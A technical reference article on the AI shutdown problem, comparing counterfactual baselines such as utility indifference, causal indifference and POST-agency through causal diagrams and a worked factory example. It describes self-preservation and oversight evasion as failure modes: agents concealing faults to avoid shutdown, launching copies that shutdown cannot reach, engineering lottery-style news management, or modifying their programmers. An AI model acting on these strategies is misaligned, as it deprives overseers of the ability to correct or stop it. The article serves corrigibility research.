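# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for a human's shutdown decision

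## Why removing influence on a decision requires a substitute for it

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an artificial agent that pursues its goal well, but stops when a human tells it to and leaves the human free to make that decision. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form, in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Shutdown is a crude kind of correction, but a small model of it is a way to study the broader property they call corrigibility, which is roughly an agent's readiness to tolerate or assist correction from outside. They did not expect anyone to attach literal buttons to real agents.

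An agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to influence the human who might switch it off. This follows from expected-value arithmetic and doesn't require a survival instinct. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a plain-language post about the 2015 paper, illustrates this with a casino. A gambler holds an even chance of $100 or $10, worth $55 on average. The casino offers to raise the chance of the larger prize to 75 per cent if the gambler will accept $90 in place of $100. The new gamble is worth $70, so the gambler takes it. An agent that does its job slightly worse in order to lower the chance of shutdown is making the same trade. The trade stops being attractive only when both outcomes are worth the same. A gambler who gets $100 whichever way a coin falls gains nothing from better odds on heads, and would lose $2.50 on average by letting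 the casino raise the chance of heads to 75 per cent and cut the tails prize to $90.

Soares and colleagues think penalising manipulation is the wrong way to prevent it. The agent would still gain by changing what the programmers believe, so the penalty would mostly give it a reason to look for methods that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They want a system that has no incentive to manipulate.

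One option is to score the agent as if its actions could not affect the human's shutdown decision. Calculating the score still requires some assumption about what the human decides, and that assumption is the baseline. Possible baselines range from assuming that the human always lets the agent continue to forecasting what the human would decide if the agent were absent, and they lead to quite different behaviour.

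### The problem as a causal diagram

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the shutdown problem as a chain of five variables:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the agent's first action. H is the human's decision, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and H = 1 lets the agent continue. D2 is the agent's second action, S indicates whether shutdown happens (S = 0 means it does), and U is utility. The arrows are causal, so an outside intervention on a node affects the nodes downstream of it but not those upstream, as Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*.

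The chain has the minimum set of arrows, and most real cases would have more. The first action usually accomplishes something itself, which adds an arrow directly from D1 to U. It may also create something that keeps running, which adds an arrow from D1 to S.

Carey and Everitt separate the agent's second action, D2, from shutdown itself, S, because the agent can comply without being fully shut down and can be shut down without complying. S = 0 requires that the agent *and any subagents* have stopped, so an agent that has launched a copy of itself can comply at D2 and still leave S at 1. A human who unplugs a robot brings about S = 0 whatever the robot chooses at D2. The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can influence H by shaping the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop. It can also fail at D2 by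 opening a new chat window when asked to stop.

U in this diagram is the human's own utility, and nobody knows how to write that down. The designer has to score the agent with two stand-ins. The normal utility, R^N, is the objective the agent has if it continues. The shutdown utility, R^S, is the objective it has if the human tells it to shut down. (Soares and colleagues write U_N and U_S, and describe the first as the programmers' untrusted first stab at their own goals, which is why anyone wants a button at all.) The simplest way to combine them is

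score = H · R^N + (1 − H) · R^S.

The agent receives R^N when H is 1 and R^S when H is 0. An agent that maximises the expected value of this score, using the true probabilities of H after each action, is an ordinary maximiser. All the baselines aim to improve on this agent.

### When an agent has a reason to control H

An agent has an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from doing so and its decision can affect the variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) requires both conditions because an earlier definition required only the first. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even if it has no way to make that happen. In the paper's example, a lecturer chooses whether to put a lecture online. This choice affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive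 to control attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because the choice doesn't affect who falls ill.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this into the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Take an optimal policy and compute its expected utility. Then compute it again with one change: the variable X takes the value it would have had under some alternative decision d, while everything else still follows from the decision the agent really made. If the two figures differ, the agent's influence over X matters to its performance. In symbols, an incentive on X is present when, for every optimal policy,

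E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account whatever the agent observes before it decides, and U here is the agent's own utility.

The definition can be checked from the diagram alone. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The path is necessary because if none leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent does, and replacing it with its value under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to utility, the replacement may change X but cannot change the utility. To prove that the path is sufficient, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, builds a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it. The agent's choice then passes unchanged through X to the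 utility node, and replacing X with its value under the opposite choice lowers the utility from 1 to 0.

A path shows that the diagram admits an incentive, which means only that *some* set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces it. If shutdown and continuation gave the agent exactly the same utility, there would be no incentive despite the path. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

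The theorem also applies only to problems with one decision, while the shutdown problem has two. The usual workaround is to fix the agent's policy at D2 and treat it as part of D1's environment. The path from D1 to U then passes through the human's decision, H, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on H.

### What cutting the arrow leaves behind

The agent's incentive to manipulate the human depends on a path, and to remove the incentive, that path must be cut between D1 and H. Cutting it after H would also remove the agent's reason to obey, because the score would no longer depend on the human's decision.

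Erasing that arrow leaves the model incomplete. In a structural causal model, the kind behind these diagrams, every variable other than a decision has a function that computes its value from its parents and some random noise. The function for H might be "request shutdown if the agent's report mentions a serious fault". Without the arrow from D1, this function lacks its input, so H is undefined, and so are D2, S and the score, which depend on it. The original model doesn't determine what the human would decide without the agent's influence, so someone has to specify a replacement for H.

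In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the substitution explicit in the mathematics of path-specific objectives, which count an action's effects only along chosen causal paths. They cut every arrow through which the agent's action could reach a protected variable, and functions further downstream receive the value the variable would have had under some default action instead of its real value. They call this imputing a "natural" distribution to the variable. Carey finds the same remedy, imputing a value to the variable that the agent should leave alone, in proposals about predictors that might make their own predictions come true and about learning systems that shift the distribution of their test data.

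Recommender systems show why the choice of substitute matters. A system rewarded for clicks may gain by making the user's opinions more predictable, because the posts it shows affect those opinions, which in turn affect the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. This model takes the place of the user's actual opinions in the objective. They warn that it must predict what the *original* user would click, without including changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. Otherwise, the influence that the designers removed returns through the model.

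In the shutdown problem, the human's decision is replaced only in the score. The real human still decides, and the agent still observes that decision before acting at D2. Carey and Everitt show this with a second chain below the real one. It starts from h′, a stand-in for the human's decision, and runs through the second action the agent would take given h′ and whether shutdown would follow, ending at the reward. The agent optimises this reward, and no arrow leads from D1 to h′. One method they analyse always sets h′ to "continue", while another gives weight to both possible decisions. Both satisfy the graphical test, so the test can't be used to choose between them, or between either of them and any other baseline that D1 cannot influence.

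### Conditioning and intervening

Even a baseline as simple as "suppose the human lets the agent continue" has two readings. Carey separates them with a lawn and a sprinkler. The sprinkler works half the time. When it works, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9, and when it does not, with probability 0.1. Someone who walks past and sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler very probably works:

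P(sprinkler works | grass healthy) = 0.9.

Suppose instead that a gardener lays healthy turf brought in from elsewhere. The grass is just as green, but it is no longer evidence about the sprinkler:

P(sprinkler works | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5.

The first calculation, conditioning, keeps only the cases in which the grass is healthy, including whatever made it healthy in those cases. The second, an intervention written do(·), replaces the function that normally determines the grass's health with a constant, so the usual causes no longer affect it and nothing upstream changes. The two calculations agree in the other direction, from sprinkler to grass. The probability of healthy grass is 0.9 whether we turn the sprinkler on or observe that it is on, because nothing upstream of the sprinkler in this model affects the grass by another route.

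The human's decision has causes, including what the agent did and what the human noticed. Conditioning on H = 1 selects the cases in which those causes led the human to let the agent run. The intervention do(H = 1) keeps the agent running whatever the human saw or thought, and an agent can exploit that difference.

### The factory example

The following example and its numbers were invented for this reference. An agent runs a factory, discovers a fault, and has four possible first actions. R^N is the factory's output. R^S is 0 if everything stops and −20 if a copy of the agent keeps running. This follows the form Carey and Everitt use, which gives 0 for a complete shutdown and a fixed penalty for anything less.

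| Action | What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Output if it continues | R^S after a shutdown request | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Tells the human about the fault | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Conceal | Hides the fault | 0.1 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Backup | Reports the fault, but starts a copy that shutdown does not reach | 0.5 | 11 | −20 | −4.5 |
| Lottery | Arranges for the human to shut it down unless a 1-in-1,000 ticket wins | 0.999 | 1,000 on a win, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 |

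The ordinary scores use the true chance of shutdown after each action. Report scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, Conceal scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, Backup scores 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−20) = −4.5, and Lottery scores 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Conceal has the highest score, so an ordinary maximiser conceals the fault.

Backup has a higher output than Report, 11 against 10, and scores lower only because of the −20. In Lottery, the ticket determines both the output and whether the human requests shutdown, so the factory would still produce nothing if it were forced to stay open after a losing ticket.

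Conceal is optimal and scores 8.1. If its output stays at 9 but the human responds as they would have to an honest report, with a 0.5 chance of shutdown, the expected score falls to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Because the two scores differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive. The whole advantage of concealment comes from its effect on H, since hiding the fault reduces output by one unit and has no other benefit.

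The designer could try to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose a complete shutdown gives the agent a fixed payoff c instead of 0. Report is then worth 5 + 0.5c, Conceal 8.1 + 0.1c and Lottery 1 + 0.999c, while Backup stays at −4.5 because its shutdown is never complete. The agent prefers Conceal when c is below 7.75, and Lottery, in which it arranges its own shutdown, when c is above roughly 8.02. It reports honestly only when c is in the narrow range between those values.

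Soares and colleagues prove that, for any action that sacrifices some normal utility and makes shutdown less likely, the agent prefers that action to an honest default whenever the fixed shutdown payoff is below some threshold. They construct one such threshold by multiplying the utility lost by manipulating by the chance of continuing under the default, dividing by the gain in the chance of continuing, and subtracting the result from the value of the manipulative action if the agent continues. For Conceal against Report, that is 9 − (1 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 7.75, the same figure as above. A second theorem shows that payoffs that are too high reward actions that cause shutdown. They consider this potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm to get the programmers to press it.

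A designer who knew every number in the table could hit the gap, but real designers don't know the numbers, and the gap changes whenever the agent finds a new option. This is a good reason to leave the fixed payoff alone and change what counts as the human's decision in the score.

### What to ask of a baseline

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for the combined objective. Under it, the agent should shut down when the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal utility. A slightly different list is more useful for comparing baselines, because putting a substitute into the score creates new problems, which the last two questions below cover.

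1. Does the agent try to sway the human? This covers pushing the decision in either direction, so it catches both Conceal and Lottery. It is a question about incentives and not about effects. An agent with no incentive to control H can still change H as a by-product of something else it does.

2. Does the agent obey a real request? Carey and Everitt define obedience as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The intervention is there for a reason. If the condition covered only requests that actually occur, an agent that had made sure no request ever came would satisfy it automatically.

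3. Does the agent prepare for shutdown? Obedience at D2 can come too late if the first action has already made a full stop impossible, as Backup does.

4. Does the agent respond to evidence that shutdown is coming? Suppose the factory learns that the owner plans to close it tonight for unrelated reasons. A sensible manager would not start a two-day batch. An agent whose score contains some fixed stand-in for the owner's decision may start it anyway.

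5. Does the agent hold accurate beliefs? An agent can predict correctly that the human will probably stop it, even though its score leaves that prediction out. A cruder design would make the agent actually believe the fiction, and a false belief about the human may spoil its other conclusions. An agent convinced that nobody will ever switch it off has to find some other explanation for a hand moving towards the switch.

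An agent could pass all five and still be unsafe. The human might not request shutdown when it is needed (a failure of what Carey and Everitt call vigilance), or the agent might have made itself so indispensable that shutting it down does harm (a failure of caution).

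## Conditioning on the decision the human makes

Utility indifference is the oldest of these methods. It keeps the agent's ordinary goal but adds a correction term to its utility when the human shuts it down, chosen so that the agent expects the same total utility whether or not the shutdown happens. Setting this term requires an estimate of what the agent would have achieved by continuing. The standard version conditions that estimate on H = 1, the cases in which the human lets the agent continue.

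### From a detonator to a shutdown button

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that preferred to survive would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defected. An AI that valued being blown up exactly as highly as defecting successfully would have no reason to do this, and Armstrong expected it to leave the explosives alone because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail. A designer could try to create this indifference by giving the explosion a fixed utility equal to that of a successful defection. But a designer who knew the utility of a successful defection would do better to change that utility to zero or minus infinity.

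Armstrong's method doesn't require that knowledge. It uses a chance event X with outcomes 0 and 1, where outcome 1 very probably sets off the explosives. All possible worlds with the same history up to X form a group. Within each group, worlds with X = 0 keep their old utility, and worlds with X = 1 receive

new utility = old utility − average over the X = 1 worlds + average over the X = 0 worlds,

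where the averages are weighted by probability. Suppose the AI's utility averages 50 in the X = 0 worlds and 3 in the X = 1 worlds. The rule adds 47 to every world with X = 1, and both averages are then 50. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X no longer depend on the probability of X = 1.

He recommends a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability stays constant. The measurement also avoids a division by zero, which would occur in the average over the X = 0 worlds if the AI could work out in advance that X = 0 was impossible.

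Nothing the AI did earlier affects the result of a quantum measurement, so conditioning on the result gives the same averages as setting it by intervention. But an agent controls some of the causes of a human's decision to shut it down.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea for agents whose utility function changes. Soares and colleagues built on that version and replaced the chance event with the programmers' decision to press the button.

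### The compensating term

In the 2015 version, the agent receives R^N if H = 1 and R^S + f(a) if H = 0, where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[R^N | H = 1; a] − E[R^S | H = 0; a].

The positive part pays the agent for what it would have achieved without the shutdown, so it has no reason to prevent one. The negative part takes away whatever it expects to get from the shutdown utility, so it has no reason to cause one. To see what the agent now maximises, write out the expected score of action a:

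E[score; a] = P(H = 1; a) · E[R^N | H = 1; a] + P(H = 0; a) · (E[R^S | H = 0; a] + f(a)).

Substituting f(a) cancels the two R^S terms and leaves E[R^N | H = 1; a] in the second bracket. Both cases are now worth the same amount and their probabilities add up to 1, so

E[score; a] = E[R^N | H = 1; a].

The probability of shutdown no longer affects the agent's first action. The agent chooses that action exactly as an R^N maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button.

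The definition looks circular, because f depends on what the agent will do at D2, which depends on the score, which contains f. Soares and colleagues resolve this by noting that f(a) is a constant once the agent has taken its first action. Adding a constant doesn't change which second action is best, so after a shutdown request the agent maximises R^S and therefore obeys.

Carey and Everitt restate the method as an algorithm, and its last line has R^N + f in the shutdown case where the 2015 definition has R^S + f. This is almost certainly a misprint, since their own description of the second action includes R^S. Taken literally, the line gives an expected score of

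E[R^N | H = 1] + P(H = 0) · (E[R^N | H = 0] − E[R^S | H = 0]),

which depends on the chance of shutdown again. The agent would also ignore requests, because after one it would still be choosing its second action to maximise R^N. (Their appendix cites Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper for the result about the first action. That result is Theorem 4, and Theorem 3 is the one about obedience.)

The factory example gives the following figures.

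| Action | Output if it continues | R^S after a shutdown request | f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Conceal | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Backup | 11 | −20 | 31 | 11 |
| Lottery | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent now prefers Report to Conceal. Hiding the fault reduces output by one unit, and the agent no longer values the lower chance of shutdown that used to make up for this loss. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent won't give up any normal utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

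But the agent doesn't choose Report either. It chooses Lottery, and if Lottery is unavailable it chooses Backup.

Backup wins because R^S subtracts 20 for leaving a copy running and f adds the 20 back. f would cancel a penalty of 20 million in the same way. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button, but it won't use even a little computing time on this if that time has any other use. They regard this failure as the harder one to repair because it follows from their requirement that the agent behave exactly like a true R^N maximiser until the button is pressed. Such a maximiser would take 11 over 10, so the agent can't give up any R^N to keep its successors obedient. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still leads agents to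 take bad gambles.

The timing of the compensating reward's calculation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper by Carey on agents that learn their goals from a human, examines a naive version in which this reward equals what the agent would expect to earn once it has reached the state where the human can press the button. This makes the agent indifferent to shutdown in that state but does not constrain its earlier choices. If avoiding the state would slightly reduce its reward, the agent lets itself be shut down. Otherwise, it may avoid the button or modify itself so that it has none. The paper suggests basing the compensating reward on what the agent would expect to earn if it avoided shutdown.

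### Acting as if shutdown were impossible

An indifferent agent can expect a shutdown and still act as if it won't happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief and explain it with a coin toss. An agent convinced that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is fixed at some constant whenever the coin lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. They prove that the two agents behave identically, whatever the constant.

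The proof requires the event to be *unriggable*: its probability must be the same whatever policy the agent follows. The human's decision in the factory is riggable, so a fixed payoff for shutdown worked there only if it was between 7.75 and about 8.02. The compensating term replaces that fixed payoff with an amount that depends on the first action.

This kind of disbelief is a problem even when the agent manipulates nobody. On the night the owner plans to close the factory, the agent still starts the two-day batch if that is the best plan for a factory that stays open. If closure were certain, E[R^N | H = 1] would be undefined because computing it would require dividing by zero, as Armstrong warned in 2010.

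### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues show that Theorem 4 doesn't rule out manipulation, though it seems to. They imagine an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the coin is independent of the button. Half of the cases without a press are heads, so the score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the score is 10. The arm raises the score by removing tails from the cases that the score counts, without changing the coin's odds. f then also gives the agent 10 in the tails case, to compensate for what it would have received without the press.

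So the agent has a strong incentive to influence when the human shuts it down, but no incentive to influence how often. Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. The philosopher David Lewis called choosing actions this way "an irrational policy of managing the news".

In the factory, the Lottery action produces 1 on average, and 999 times in 1,000 it produces nothing and ends in shutdown. It scores 1,000 because the score is conditional on the factory staying open, which happens only if the ticket wins. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite a 2014 post by Fallenstein that calls such schemes infinite improbability drives, after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The good outcome can be arbitrarily unlikely, so a one-in-a-billion ticket for a prize of 2,000 would score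 higher than the one in the table.

This is the difference between conditioning and intervening. If nothing affected both the human's decision and the output, E[R^N | H = 1] would equal E[R^N | do(H = 1)] and the lottery would be worthless. But the ticket affects both. Intervening to keep the factory open would not turn a losing ticket into a winning one, and the average output would be 1. Carey and Everitt's diagram, with its stand-in fixed at "continue", describes utility indifference accurately only when the decision and the output have no common cause such as the ticket.

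An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its luck is poor, so that the humans shut it down in those cases. It could also gain by preventing shutdowns. If the humans tend to intervene just when the agent has received what it regards as very good news, they remove the cases it most wants to keep in its score. Soares and colleagues warn that it would then have an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer react that way. R^N is an untrusted first attempt at a goal, so very good news by its standard may be just when a human should step in.

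### Repairs for the lottery problem

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the news problem but did not work out the details. Others then proposed several fixes, in online discussion of the paper and elsewhere.

One obvious option is to hold the probability of shutdown fixed in the score. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a forum post, considers a general form of this, in which the probability of the protected variable no longer depends on the agent's action. With weights of one half on each decision, the factory scores are 0.5 × 10 = 5 for Report, 4.5 for Conceal, 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 20 = −4.5 for Backup and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 for Lottery. The penalty for the copy counts again, so Backup drops to last place, but Lottery still wins easily. A commenter pointed out this flaw three years later, claiming that the outcome then looks excellent whether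 or not somebody pushes the button. In the factory, Lottery wins even though a shutdown means a losing ticket and no output, because its score when nobody pushes the button is high enough to put it ahead.

Some readers of the 2015 paper considered adding E[R^N | H = 1] to E[R^S | H = 0], which is the same thing with every score doubled. Another reader objected that the agent would now manage the news from both sides, arranging for the human to press the button after news that is bad for R^N and not to press it after news that is bad for R^S.

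A better repair calculates the payment from what has actually happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this for an agent that has to switch from one objective to another. At the moment of the switch, the agent receives a one-off correction. For a switch from R^N to R^S it is

correction = V*(R^N, h) − V(R^S, h),

where h is everything the agent has observed so far, V*(R^N, h) is the most normal utility it could expect by carrying on from there, and V(R^S, h) is what it expects from the new objective. They prove that the agent behaves optimally for the old objective before the switch and for the new one after it.

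In their example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half the attendees are adults, and judging by looks whether someone is an adult is correct two times in three. The robot loses a point when a human check, which covers 1 per cent of attendees, finds a wrong wristband. At the bar it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Giving wristbands only to people who look old enough is worth 149/300, about 0.5 points per person, and giving one to everybody is worth 0.99, so the robot gives one to everybody. With a correction between the two jobs, extra wristbands earn it nothing, so it hands them out according to how old people look and still serves drinks according to who has a wristband.

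In the factory, h includes the ticket. After a losing ticket the agent could produce nothing by carrying on, so it receives no compensation, and Lottery is worth 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1. Report is worth 10 and Conceal 9. Readers of the 2015 paper proposed the same change, replacing the average over cases without a press with the best normal utility available after the observation the agent actually made. Armstrong's 2010 formula also compares worlds with a shared history, but after a losing ticket there are no worlds without a press to average over. The 2017 formula avoids this problem because it uses what the agent could achieve by carrying on, which is defined even when a press was certain.

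The agent now picks Backup, at 11. The correction still refunds the penalty for the copy.

"Carrying on" is also a difficulty because the payment depends on what the agent could produce after the human has just asked it to stop, and a human who sees the factory still running may cut the power. Suppose output after an ignored request is r, whether or not the agent reported the fault. Report is then worth 5 + 0.5r and Conceal 8.1 + 0.1r, so the agent hides the fault whenever r is below 7.75. This is the same threshold as in the fixed-payoff scheme, because r has taken the place of the payoff c. The repair works only if the agent calculates r as though the human would not resist.

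Another suggestion from the discussion gives R^S a fixed weight p and R^N a weight of 1 − p when the agent chooses its first action. Both utilities are calculated from the observation the agent actually makes. Compared with Report, Backup then gains one unit with weight 1 − p and loses 20 with weight p, so Report is better whenever p is above 1/21. Causal indifference, which intervenes on H, is closely related to this proposal.

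None of these versions gives the agent much reason to keep the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward, and suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new objective to make it more stable. In 2010 Armstrong thought that an indifferent AI redesigning itself would normally stay indifferent, but warned that this was not automatic, since the AI might, for example, raise the value it places on defecting in worlds where the chance event never takes place.

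### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the compensating term and changes which outcomes the agent compares. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means it may prefer one trajectory to another only if the two are equally long.

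Suppose a factory agent can run for one day and make 10 units, or for two days and make 20. An ordinary maximiser prefers two days. Utility indifference adds a compensation term f to the agent's utility to make the two outcomes exactly equal, but a small error in f makes the agent prefer one of them again. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between them without anyone having to calculate f, and it still has none if the two-day output rises to 21. It does prefer 21 units in two days to 20 units in two days, so it has a reason to work well however long it runs.

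Real agents choose between actions that can each lead to several trajectories with different probabilities, and POST alone doesn't determine those choices. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply what he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probability distribution over trajectory lengths. Such an agent gains nothing from Conceal, whose only advantage is to make the longer run more likely.

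Whether this reopens the lottery problem depends on how the agent calculates the value of each length. An agent can ignore how probable the lengths are and still treat each length as evidence. If it takes the expected utility *given* that the run is long, a long run after Lottery means the ticket won. With equal weights on the short and the long run, Lottery then scores 500 and Report 5, exactly as when the designer fixes the probability of shutdown. The problem disappears only if the agent evaluates the long run as though something outside the model had fixed its length, which would leave the ticket's odds unchanged and reduce Lottery's score to 0.5. Neutrality+ as stated doesn't require this, so on the natural reading the lottery problem returns.

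One defence of the proposal is that the agent would do such things openly. It won't give anything up to make an early shutdown less likely, so it won't give anything up to hide a scheme from people who might respond by shutting it down. The same reasoning applies to an agent that builds subagents. This openness is an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but it depends on what the overseers do when they notice the scheme. Hiding the scheme would have gained the agent nothing if they switch it off, but up to 495 points if they take away the lottery ticket and leave it running. That gain comes from the scheme itself, not from a longer run.

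Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained both reinforcement-learning agents and language models along these lines in *Towards shutdownable agents* (2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the reinforcement-learning experiments, in which agents move around gridworlds (small maps of squares) and collect coins before the game ends. Moving onto a certain square presses a button that makes the game longer. The training reward, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories (DReST), is smaller for lengths that the agent keeps choosing, so the agent learns to vary them.

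The experiments score each agent on two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about every possible game length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most any policy could be expected to collect in the same number of steps, so an agent isn't marked down for collecting less in a short game.

High scores on both measures would show that training can remove a preference for longer runs, at least in small worlds. They would be relevant to the lottery problem only if the gridworld let the agent make the length of the game depend on its luck. A direct test would hide a random number of coins, let the agent find out how many there are before it reaches the button, and check whether it presses the button mainly in games with many coins. An agent could press the button only in the half of its games with the most coins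 and still have a perfect Neutrality score.

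## Setting the button by intervention

Causal indifference also scores the agent as if the human had made a particular decision, but it sets that decision by intervention, so losing lottery tickets still count in the average. Carey and Everitt credit the method to Jessica Taylor, who described it in 2016.

The method relies on the distinction between a human wanting a shutdown and then pressing the button, which the five-variable chain leaves out. The interventions do(H = 0) and do(H = 1) set the button without changing what the human wants. The wish and the button nearly always agree in ordinary life, but they often disagree under an intervention, and this causes both of the problems Taylor found.

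### A die that sometimes overrides the button

Taylor describes the intervention as a physical mechanism controlled by a hidden three-sided die. With a very small probability ε, the die lands on *a* and the mechanism stops the button from going down, even if someone pushes it. With the same probability, the die lands on *b* and the mechanism presses the button. Otherwise, the die lands on a blank side and the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die.

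The agent's utility is q · R^N if the die lands on *a*, (1 − q) · R^S if it lands on *b*, and zero if it lands blank, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Its expected utility is therefore

ε · ( q · E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + (1 − q) · E[R^S | do(H = 0)] ).

The interventions appear because neither the agent nor the human affects the die. Worlds in which the die lands on *a* are like all other worlds except that the button stays up. Armstrong's quantum measurement worked for the same reason. Since ε multiplies the whole expression, it doesn't change which action is best, so a designer could drop the die and use the part in brackets as the objective.

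Before anyone can press the button, the agent maximises the weighted average of the two utilities. It has no reason to push or guard the button, because pushing makes no difference in the worlds that count. If it then sees that the button is down, the die can't have landed on *a*, so only R^S counts and the agent shuts down. If the button is up, only R^N counts and the agent carries on. When a human presses the button, the die has almost certainly landed blank, but the agent can't tell this from a world in which the die landed on *b*, so it shuts down.

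This works only if the die is hidden from the agent. If the agent knew the die had landed blank, it would expect zero whatever it did and have no reason to obey.

Taylor expects this agent to gather resources before the time when the button may be pressed and to put off important decisions until afterwards, because it will then know which of its two utilities to pursue. This is a mild form of preparing for shutdown, though gathering resources in the meantime may cause other problems.

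The weight q determines how much the agent prepares for shutdown. With q close to 1, the agent plans almost entirely for continuing, which gives an interventional version of utility indifference. The designer could instead set q to the true probability that the button stays up. That probability depends on what the agent does, which depends on q, so the designer has to find a value of q that matches the behaviour it produces. The designer then has to hold q fixed while the agent chooses, because if the agent's choice could change q, the ordinary incentive to avoid shutdown would return. In the factory example, q = 0.5 is consistent because the agent then reports the fault, and an honest report leads to shutdown half the time.

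### Equal weights in the factory

Carey and Everitt use equal weights and choose the policy that maximises

E[R^N | do(H = 1)] + E[R^S | do(H = 0)].

Halving this sum doesn't change the ranking, and it makes the scores comparable with the earlier ones.

| Action | Average output under do(H = 1) | R^S under do(H = 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Conceal | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Backup | 11 | −20 | −4.5 |
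| Lottery | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent reports the fault and doesn't start a copy. Lottery's value falls from 1,000 under utility indifference to 0.5, and Backup ranks last because no compensating term offsets its penalty.

The penalty deters the agent from Backup only if it is greater than q/(1 − q), so the size needed depends on the chosen weight. At equal weights it has to exceed 1. At q = 0.99 it has to exceed 99, and the penalty of 20 in the factory example would no longer be enough.

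Carey and Everitt prove a general version of this. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and leaves the human vigilant. If R^S is −k whenever anything is still running after a request, causal indifference produces a shutdown-instructable agent for some k, on two conditions. The first is that an obedient policy exists. Their model has finitely many policies, so there is a smallest chance of failing to stop among the disobedient ones, and a large enough k makes the expected penalty from even that chance greater than anything the agent could gain in R^N.

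The corresponding result for utility indifference needs much stronger assumptions. Obedience must be possible after whatever first action an R^N maximiser would take. The factory fails this condition because the maximiser would choose Backup, which makes obedience impossible. Every decision by the human must also have a positive probability. Causal indifference doesn't need this, since do(H = 0) is well defined even if nobody would ever press the button.

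The second condition is that the highest-scoring policies also leave the human vigilant and the agent safe to shut down. Carey and Everitt assume this, but the score doesn't guarantee it. In the factory, the agent tells the human about the fault only because hiding it reduces output by one unit.

A separate proposal on an online forum gets equal weights by editing the agent's causal model. The edit deletes every arrow into the stop button and sets the probability that the button is pressed to one half. In the proposal's example, an AI is filling a cauldron, and the stop button won't work until the AI repairs a circuit breaker. An AI certain that nobody will press the button regards the repair as a waste of time. With the edited model, the AI accepts a small loss to make the repair, because it gives half its weight to a world in which the button is pressed and the AI needs to stop.

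The proposal also writes this as a utility function that divides each utility by the true probability of its button state. If the agent uses that function with the unedited model, the probabilities cancel and leave E[R^N | H = 1] + E[R^S | H = 0], the conditional sum under which Lottery wins, so fixing the odds at one half achieves little unless the designer also removes the arrows.

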